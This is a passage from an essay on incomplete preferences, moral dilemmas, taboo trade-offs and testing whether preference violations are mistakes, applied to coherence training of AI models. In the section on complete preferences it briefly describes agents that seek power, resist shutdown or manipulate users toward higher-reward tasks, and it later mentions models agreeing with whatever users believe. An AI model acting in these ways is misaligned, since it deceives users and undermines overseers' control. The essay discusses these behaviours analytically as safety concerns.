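Asking more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model picks L+ over L 95 per cent of the time and splits evenly on the other pairs. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put P halfway between the two legal careers, and predict that L+ will beat P 66 per cent of the time and that P will beat L equally often. Training on those scores would teach the model that $1,000 affects the choice between law and philosophy, a judgment it never made.

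Allowing the answer "neither is better" changes the data to one preference, for L+ over L, and two unranked pairs. But the penalty has to change too. If the program treats "neither" as indifference, it will infer that L equals P and P equals L+, so L should equal L+, and it will report a contradiction. Tak and colleagues' test of completeness would also penalize these judgments. A better test would offer "equally good" and "can't be ranked" as separate answers.

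The penalty could then check whether the gaps can be filled in a way that satisfies the other axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that a rational agent's preferences can be completed in this way. Each of the three rankings in the table fills the gaps this way, so the penalty would be zero. A cycle of strict preferences would still count as a violation, because filling in other gaps would not remove it.

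A model could also avoid this penalty by saying that nothing can be ranked. To prevent this, developers would need to include pairs with clear answers, such as L+ and L, and improvements large enough to settle a hard case. Most of Yamin and colleagues' models learned to say when they lacked the information to decide, which suggests that training can teach a model to withhold an answer selectively.

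### When a small improvement changes nothing

Tests that vary an option by degrees are harder to interpret if a model's ranking can have gaps. In the seven-step test by Ajayi and colleagues, a model passes if it never chooses an improved version of an option less often than a worse one against the same rival. A model that chooses the option 50 per cent of the time at every step therefore passes, but it may have no ranking of the two options, it may not notice the improvements, or it may always pick whichever option comes first, which gives 50 per cent when the tester averages over both orders.

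The tester can separate these possibilities by comparing two versions of an option directly, checking the results for each order separately, and trying much larger changes. A model that is sensitive to improvements should choose the better version in a direct comparison. If its ranking has a gap, a large enough improvement should usually make it choose the improved option, and a large enough loss should make it choose the rival. A model that always picks the first option will keep doing so after either change.

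A model with a gap in its ranking can also fail the test. If it tossed a coin each time, its rates would vary by chance, and with 20 independent tosses per version it would pass only about twice in a thousand attempts. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this randomness by having models give their most probable answer each time. But if a model has no view, some trivial feature of the wording may decide which answer is most probable, and that answer can change from one version to the next. Since the researchers allowed only forced choices, some of the recorded failures may come from unranked pairs. The models' accuracy in direct comparisons of two versions fits this explanation, though it doesn't rule out real incoherence.

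### Should an AI system have complete preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximizing one utility function across every situation is the wrong standard for AI. They deny that rationality requires completeness, and they point out that many utility functions are too hard to compute with, so even a very capable system might only approximate them. The standard also predicts little by itself, because almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximizes some utility function.

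They also see two advantages in leaving an assistant's preferences incomplete. The first is that the assistant can be more faithful to people whose preferences are also incomplete. An assistant with a complete ranking of careers might steer users who have not yet formed a preference toward the careers it ranks highest. The second is safety, since theoretical work suggests that agents maximizing many kinds of utility function would seek power and resist being shut down.

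Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for writing a poem and 3 for checking a tax form. If it maximizes its total reward across all tasks, it has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for poems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, following Thornley's work on shutdown, that the assistant have complete preferences only among outcomes with the same sequence of tasks. It would still try to check the tax form well, but would have no preference about which of the two tasks it was asked to do. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems, and they don't claim that an agent with complete preferences could never be safe.

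The proposal removes the assistant's reason to manipulate the user. But an agent with no preference between two outcomes may bring about either, so developers would still need a rule against manipulation.

Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can miss out on gains. *Why Not Subagents?* models such an agent as a committee that accepts a trade only if every member prefers it. Suppose a committee of two will be offered one of two equally likely trades. One raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and the other does the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts them, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each can expect to gain 1. Such agreements make the committee behave more like an agent with a single utility function. They may be worthwhile when the probabilities are known, but they don't show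 that the members' values can be ranked in every case.

Ajayi and colleagues defend coherence for a different reason, arguing that people can't trust an agent unless its choices in one situation help predict its choices in others. They suggest that their test could eventually supply a training signal. Predictability matters, but a model can be predictable without having complete preferences. A model that reliably reports that it can't rank law and philosophy, and reliably prefers the better-paid version of the same legal job, is easier to predict than one that produces a new ranking each time someone forces it to choose.

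## Moral dilemmas and conflicting obligations

Someone who can't rank law and philosophy may choose either career without doing anything wrong. Moral dilemmas, if there are any, are worse. A person in one ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither obligation overrides the other. Whatever they do, they fail to do something they ought to have done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* contrasts this with an easier conflict from Plato. You have borrowed a weapon from a friend, who has since lost his mind and wants it back. People ought to return what they borrow, but the duty to prevent harm overrides that duty here, and you can return the weapon when he recovers. Because one duty overrides the other, the conflict is not a dilemma.

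Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. A student wanted to join the Free French forces, to avenge a brother who had died in the German offensive of 1940 and to fight an evil regime. But he lived with his mother and was her one consolation. Perhaps he would have known which duty was stronger if he had known how much difference he could make to the war. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Missing facts can't explain her dilemma, and ranking moral rules wouldn't help her, because the same rule protects both children.

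### How two duties produce a contradiction

Kant, Mill and many other philosophers assumed that a good moral theory allows no dilemmas. One reason is that a dilemma, such as that of Sartre's student choosing between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, leads to a contradiction when we add two plausible rules.

1. The student ought to do A.
2. The student ought to do B.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
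4. If he ought to do A and ought to do B, then he ought to do both. (Philosophers call this rule agglomeration.)
5. If he ought to do both, then he can do both. (This applies the rule that "ought" implies "can".)
6. He ought to do both, from 1, 2 and 4.
7. He can do both, from 5 and 6. This contradicts 3.

Bernard Williams rejected step 4 in a 1965 article. On his view, someone in the student's position thinks he ought to do each thing but doesn't think he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both.

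Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about dilemmas but argues that we can't give up agglomeration entirely. In an example from John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. He should clearly perform the alternative service, but this follows only if we combine his two duties. Beirlaen therefore combines duties only when the person can fulfil both, which lets us combine Smith's duties but not those of Sartre's student.

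E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected step 5 instead. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gives a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on dilemmas: if "ought" implied "can", people could escape a duty to attend a meeting by deliberately missing the train. This is a good reason to doubt the rule when people cause their own inability, but the student didn't cause his.

Other philosophers keep both rules and deny that steps 1 and 2 are both true. Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, so a full statement of the rule about caring for parents would include its exceptions. He allowed that people can trap themselves, for instance by making two promises that they know conflict, but he didn't think this revealed a deep flaw in morality. Michael Zimmerman and others say that Sophie has a single duty, to save one child or the other. Most people think this way about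 a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, but the view is harder to accept when the choice also selects a child to be killed.

A second derivation uses neither of the disputed rules. It assumes that if one act makes another unavoidable, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. The student ought to join up, which makes leaving his mother unavoidable, so he ought to leave her. He also ought to stay with her, so leaving is both required and forbidden. Even most people who believe dilemmas exist hesitate to accept that, and they commonly reject the assumption. There is some reason to reject it apart from dilemmas. You can't help a robbery victim unless a robbery has happened, so on this assumption a duty to help the victim would seem to imply that the robbery ought to have happened.

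Spreading duties would also spoil Beirlaen's solution. If the student ought to stay, then he ought to stay or learn the trumpet, since staying satisfies that duty. He also ought to join up, and he can fulfil both duties by joining up and learning the trumpet, so Beirlaen's rule combines them. But joining up rules out staying, so he can fulfil the combined duty only by learning the trumpet, and he now has a duty to learn it. A program that checked a model's stated obligations by these rules could turn one dilemma into a duty to do almost anything. Beirlaen's own system avoids this because it lets duties spread only through logic, not through facts about what the student can do at the same time.

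### What remains after the choice

Another argument for dilemmas appeals to moral residue, the guilt, regret or duty to make amends that remains after the best available act. If the student joins up, he will feel guilty about leaving his mother, and we would think less of him if he felt no guilt. If he stays, guilt about the war would be just as fitting. Since guilt is fitting only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way. Williams and the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus are the best-known defenders of this argument.

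One reply is that regret can be fitting without wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Regret can be as intense as guilt, so we can't tell from the strength of the student's feeling which of the two he should have. Anyone who insists that he should feel guilty assumes that he did wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove.

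Critics also argue that people sometimes need to make amends even when they have done nothing wrong. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise so that they can help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was expecting them. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) likewise holds that one may owe an apology without having done the wrong thing. In a more extreme case, Bill is driving carefully when a seven-year-old on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill isn't at fault, yet it would be disturbing to hear him say that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

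These replies seem to defeat the argument by conceding that someone who does the right thing can still owe something to others. Regret alone would not be enough, since the student could equally regret a fire at a neighbour's house. If he joins up, both sides can agree that he should explain himself to his mother and find someone to look after her, and they disagree only about whether he also wronged her.

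### Principles that could all be obeyed

Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas do not show that a person's principles are inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) gives the example of a promise to meet a student that conflicts with a duty to help an accident victim. The two rules are consistent because a person could obey both in a world without the accident. Williams mentions a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. His rules are inconsistent because he couldn't obey both in any possible world.

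This gives developers a weaker test for a model's principles. A strict test would record an error whenever two principles require incompatible acts, while Marcus's test records one only if there is no possible case in which the model could follow them all. A model that tells lawyers to keep their clients' confidences and to be honest with the court would fail the strict test whenever a client lied under oath, but it would pass Marcus's test.

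McConnell uses the same conflict to show that the weaker test guarantees little. Knowing that clients tell the truth in some other possible world doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Similarly, a model whose principles pass the test still has to give advice when those principles conflict.

The test is also too easy to pass as it stands, because "always tell patients their diagnosis" and "never tell patients their diagnosis" can both be obeyed in a world without patients. A developer should therefore look for a case in which every principle applies and the model can follow them all. Counting how often the principles clash in ordinary cases would also help. Marcus thought that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make such clashes rare, which is different from declaring each clash a mistake.

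Some conflicts involve two people instead of one. In another of McConnell's examples, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the only shop that sells it has one left. Neither knows about the other. Each ought to buy the doll, but only one can. A model that advised them separately could tell each to buy it without contradicting itself, so a consistency check shouldn't pool its advice to different users as if one person had to follow all of it.

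### Values that people refuse to price

People sometimes object to being asked to compare two things at all. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or their friendships find the question morally offensive, not just difficult. Psychologists call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to trade for ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

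In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked politically active students about five routine purchases, such as food and legal services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Libertarians hardly objected to the taboo purchases, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

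In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another boy needs the same liver. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and others that he thought for a long time. The table shows their average outrage at his decision.

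| Robert's decision | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, not the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Saves the money, not Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny, not the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy, not Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants thought worse of Robert for hesitating over the money, even if he then saved Johnny. When he had to choose between the boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

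An economist might call the reaction to the money an error, because better equipment might save more children than Johnny's operation would. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Pointing out that the $1 million could save other patients adds a relevant fact, so a person who then changes their mind may be correcting a mistake, whereas calling the sale of votes routine adds no such fact.

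Other evidence suggests a commitment. According to Econlib, 90 per cent of the people in one of Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in organs and adoption rights, and 60 per cent still did after he changed the proposals to meet their practical objections. So for many of them, the objections they gave were not the whole reason. They may have been reporting a stubborn feeling, or they may have thought that merely treating some things as comparable with money damages those things, as Raz thinks it does with companionship.

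Commitment is a better reason for refusing to compare values in friendship than in hospital budgets. Someone who won't put a price on a friendship gives up only their own money. A director who refuses to compare Johnny's operation with other uses of $1 million still spends the money on something, and patients he has never met may be worse off as a result. A developer could reasonably let a model decline to price a friendship, but should expect it to compare uses of a hospital budget and to explain that people may die whichever option is chosen.

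### Judging more than the verdict

Right-or-wrong labels are a poor fit for Sartre's student, who must choose between enlisting and staying with his mother. Suppose a dataset asks whether it would be wrong for him to leave her and whether it would be wrong to stay. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas may answer "yes" to both. Someone who thinks his only duty is to do one or the other will answer "no" to both. A rule that exactly one of the two acts must be wrong excludes both pairs of answers. Internal Coherence Maximization applies a rule like this to pairs of claims. Training with such a rule could produce a model whose answer is always that he should enlist, however the question is worded or ordered, with no mention of what he owes his mother. Some moral datasets leave out cases on which raters disagree, which avoids a false label but teaches the model nothing about such conflicts.

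Confidence in a verdict is also a poor guide to whether anything remains to be done. In two experiments reported in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner found that how difficult people found a decision and how bad they felt about it followed different patterns. Sacred values can make a choice easy even when people feel bad about it.

Most moral tests of models focus on the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, and 75 per cent compared them with reference answers. Only 15 per cent checked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning that thoughtful people could accept it. About half asked the models for reasons, but none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on those reasons.

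Snoswell and his colleagues would instead look for reasonable verdicts, adequate reasons for them, consistency across morally similar cases, and reasonable mistakes. Coherence training bears most directly on consistency.

*MoReBench* (2025) focuses on the reasons given in an answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular consideration, explain how two considerations interact, or avoid harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. An answer gets full marks if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight.

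The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments that the experts had deliberately written to be better or worse received significantly different scores. A test can therefore allow for either verdict and still distinguish good reasoning from bad.

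In the researchers' tests, neither a model's size nor its performance in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score. The models also handled Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics better than other moral theories.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores underrate the models, because a good answer need not mention every relevant consideration. They had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and measured how much of the experts' content the models' criteria covered. The table compares this coverage with the models' scores for ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, both in per cent.

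| Model | Coverage by its list | Score for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 per cent of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's generality requirement. Rewriting those rubrics to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

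The claim that a low score can come from leaving things out seems right, since even the experts' best arguments fell far short of full marks. But a list of criteria is a generous test, because an answer can mention every consideration without weighing any of them. A model may list the mother's loneliness, for example, and still be unable to work out what her son should do about it. Two small models covered more of the considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

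A criterion could test for this directly. If an answer advises the student to enlist, it should say what he then owes his mother, and if it advises him to stay, it should say what he can still do for the resistance. Two models could both meet this criterion while giving opposite advice, and giving the same advice every time would not be enough to meet it.

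## Telling a mistake from a considered exception

A developer who wants to train away mistakes but keep considered exceptions can tell them apart by showing people their own violations and seeing whether they change their minds. Leonard Savage did this with his own Allais choices, which violated his sure-thing principle.

### Savage's revision

During a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais gave Savage his two choice problems. Savage made the usual choices, which broke an axiom of the theory he was presenting there. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how Savage later changed his mind.

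In Savage's version, the prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million. In the second choice, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. He then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and ignored the 89 that pay the same either way. On the other 11 tickets, both choices come down to whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would rather keep the gift, so he reversed his second choice. Savage wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still found his original answer attractive.

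The axiom alone doesn't determine which choice to reverse. Someone who would take the ten chances in eleven could satisfy the axiom by reversing the first choice instead. Dietrich and his co-authors think Savage reversed the second because he trusted the preferences he formed while looking at the tickets. The difference seemed trifling when he compared 10 per cent with 11, but in the lottery that percentage point is a ticket that pays either a fortune or nothing.

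Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the increase seems small. The man realizes he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. But Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain why one way of looking at the price is correct and the other mistaken. Another person could follow Savage's reasoning about the tickets, go back to the percentages and prefer the long shot again.

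### Gilboa's test

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after being shown an analysis of it. By this test, Savage's original answers were irrational for Savage, but the same answers can be rational for someone who hears his argument and still keeps them. A violation that passes the test is close to a considered exception.

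The test can wrongly pass or fail people. Those who don't understand the analysis, or can't be bothered to reconsider, will pass. Mongin (2017) notes that Gilboa recognizes this problem. People who give in to an expert will fail, even if their original choice was sound. Savage would probably have rejected the test for another reason. He thought his principle had a claim to universality, so other people's refusal to accept it would not have convinced him it was wrong.

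### Early experiments

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, studied 38 business people. They made choices like Allais's, phrased as financial decisions, and then read two answers supposedly written by other participants. One defended independence and the other defended choosing a certain gain. The participants said which answer they preferred and why, and later discussed their choices in an interview.

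By the time of the interview, they had moved towards the axiom. But an interviewer can persuade people of an argument while trying only to clarify it. Mongin adds that MacCrimmon didn't report how many of those who moved made choices that matched the reasons they accepted.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Of their 29 participants, 59 per cent made the Allais choices at first. Each participant then read an argument for the opposite position, from either a fictional "Dr S", who argued like Savage, or a fictional "Dr A", who argued like Allais, and chose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. They rated Savage's argument higher but then tended to choose as Allais would. Slovic and Tversky couldn't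 reconcile the two experiments. At the least, the results suggest people can approve of an argument without being willing to act on it.

### Choosing an axiom, then breaking it

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on this question since Gilboa's proposal. Some ask people to endorse axioms in the abstract before showing them their violations, while others go straight to showing people their choices.

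In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) took the abstract approach with 110 participants, mostly students. They explained six rules using coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles, and asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow each rule automatically or preferred to choose for themselves. The participants then made 33 choices among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had adopted saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

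On average, about 85 per cent of participants adopted each axiom, but those who adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't. The table shows, in per cent, how participants dealt with conflicts between their choices and the axioms they had adopted. "Stochastic dominance" means choosing the gamble with the better chance of beating any given prize. "Branch independence" means that if two gambles share a part, changing that part in the same way in both doesn't change which gamble is preferred.

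| Axiom | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Menu independence | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Stochastic dominance | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six | 47 | 13 | 37 |

(The remaining cases are mostly people who changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

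The participants usually treated cycles and menu effects among gambles as mistakes. They stood by violations of independence more often, and by violations of stochastic dominance even more often, although stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom beforehand. It is hard to think of a good reason to prefer a gamble that is worse in this way when only money is at stake, so many of these people probably didn't see how the rule applied to their choices. The same confusion may explain why people stood by violations of independence, so that result may not support Allais. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three axioms people were least likely to enforce all involve mixtures of gambles, and that their data can't separate disagreement from confusion.

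Fatigue also contributed. In a version that charged participants $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. So a violation that someone keeps isn't necessarily a considered exception.

### Correction or deference

People may also revise their choices because they think a rule from an experimenter must be right. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. Only about 11 per cent of participants adopted a given opposite rule, so they weren't simply accepting every rule they were offered.

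Participants who did adopt an opposite rule sometimes deferred to it. They changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped it in 35 per cent. Those who had adopted both an axiom and its opposite changed their choices in 40 per cent of conflicts with the axiom and 19 per cent of conflicts with the opposite. Deference or confusion might therefore explain up to about half of this group's revisions to fit the axiom, but probably not all.

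The results for independence are less reassuring. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite. They also dropped the two rules about equally often. Online participants may have paid less attention than the students, but their revisions are poor evidence that breaking independence is a mistake.

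The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When their choices broke independence, people with below-average scores changed the choices 36 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom 17 per cent of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. Those who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds before their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. These are only correlations, but they don't suggest that careful thought leads people to accept independence.

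Giving people arguments on both sides may separate mistakes from exceptions better. When other researchers repeated Slovic and Tversky's design with 147 people and real payments, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle before reading an argument against their choices and 61 did so afterwards, but only 28 did so both times. Before the arguments, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, which has no well-known argument behind it. The reverse pattern faded partly because nobody in the experiment read an argument for it. Most of the later violations therefore had a known argument behind them, but 31 of the 50 people who showed Allais's pattern had obeyed the principle until they read the argument for breaking it.

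Mongin proposes a further check in which participants make some choices, say which general rules they accept, and then face new problems. Someone whose final choices fit the rules they accept would count as rational, whether those rules agree with expected utility or with Allais. Because the problems are new, people couldn't pass by repeating their old answers. Mongin reports that a 2017 doctoral thesis by Eli used a procedure of this kind. Among the participants who counted as rational, more endorsed a rule of preferring certainty than a rule based on expected utility, though Mongin thinks the result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

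All these experiments concern money. If most people correct a cycle among $30 gambles, that is a good reason to train a model to avoid such cycles, but it is weak evidence about whether people would give up one of their judgments about torture and mosquito bites.

### Letting principles change too

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could change either the rule or the choice. Reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls and Nelson Goodman introduced, also allows both kinds of change. When people's principles conflict with their judgments about cases, they revise whichever seems less credible.

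Suppose a hospital director believes that only results matter, but also thinks that tossing a coin between two patients with equal claims to a kidney is better than picking a favourite. The director could give up the judgment about the coin or amend the principle so that fair chances matter too. The amended principle then needs testing on other cases. If it implies that the hospital should toss a coin between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and one who would gain a month, the director may restrict the principle to patients with equal claims.

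Coherence training penalizes conflict between the axioms and a set of judgments about cases, and it can reduce that conflict only by changing the judgments. Reflective equilibrium can change the judgments, the axioms or both. Coherence training would have to remove the director's preference for the coin toss, because the program has no way to detect that the axiom left something out.

A person who is free to change their principles can bring V to zero by giving up all of them, so they also have to consider how much they lose with each revision. Philosophers haven't agreed on a precise procedure for this. Reflective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee good values, since a prejudiced person can find principles to match their prejudices. But it does let a person keep a sound judgment that conflicts with a faulty principle.

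### The case for starting from axioms

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) would give axioms more authority. It argues that people are fairly good at stating rational axioms but rather bad at following them, so an AI system trained on their observed choices may copy their lapses instead of serving their real interests. The paper prefers "prescriptive" alignment, which starts from explicit axioms that people can inspect.

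Their main example is transitivity. People often choose in cycles while fully agreeing that they shouldn't, especially when they have many options to keep track of. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that prevents this by adding whatever follows from a person's answers instead of asking about it. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the program records a preference for A over C.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results support part of this argument, since most of their participants endorsed transitivity and corrected their cycles. For choosing among many similar products, the method would save time and remove slips. But it prevents people from expressing a considered exception. Suppose a program asked one of Temkin's audiences only about neighbouring pains in the series that leads from torture to mosquito bites. It would record that they prefer two years of torture to one extra bite a month,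 without asking them to compare the two. The order of the questions also matters, because in any cycle of three the program would record the opposite of people's actual judgment about whichever pair it hadn't yet asked about.

The argument is even weaker for independence and completeness. Rodemann and colleagues rely on widely accepted axioms, but thoughtful people dispute both of these. Someone who rejects an axiom after considering what it implies isn't failing to follow a rule they accept.

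### Models that revise their own beliefs

Betz and Richardson tried to give language models something like reflective equilibrium. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), they simulated societies of authors who each had a consistent view of how to rank a set of items. The simulated authors wrote in a simple artificial language that could express only rankings, and Betz and Richardson trained small models on the texts. The models' beliefs roughly followed the share of authors who held each one, so they could be inconsistent even though every author was consistent, as with the majority votes on the kidney.

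Betz and Richardson then had each model write out what followed from a few of its current beliefs, trained it on that text, and repeated the process. The inconsistencies fell substantially, and the beliefs eventually stabilized. Models that started with more coherent beliefs changed less.

This was an early demonstration that a model can become more consistent by working through its own beliefs, though it covers only part of what Rawls had in mind. The models could revise their beliefs about the order of the items, but their language could not express the idea that the items might not form a single order.

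The paper also shows how easily researchers can mistake a dilemma for an error. One of its examples of inconsistency comes from Delphi, a model trained on moral judgments. Delphi judged it wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas could accept all three judgments.

Developers could adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to test a current model's value judgments. They could ask the model which principles it accepts, show it where those principles conflict with its judgments about cases, and let it revise the principle, the judgment, or neither. New cases would show whether the revision lasted. Developers would also need to repeat the test with opposite principles as a control, because language models often agree with whatever a user seems to believe. If a model gives up judgments as readily to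 satisfy the opposite of transitivity as to satisfy transitivity itself, its revisions aren't evidence that the original judgments were mistakes.

A model that passed this test might still be defending views it acquired in training. Developers could therefore run the procedure with people too, using moral cases instead of gambles and presenting the best arguments on each side. They could then penalize the violations that nearly everyone withdraws and leave alone those that many people still defend when they recur in new cases.
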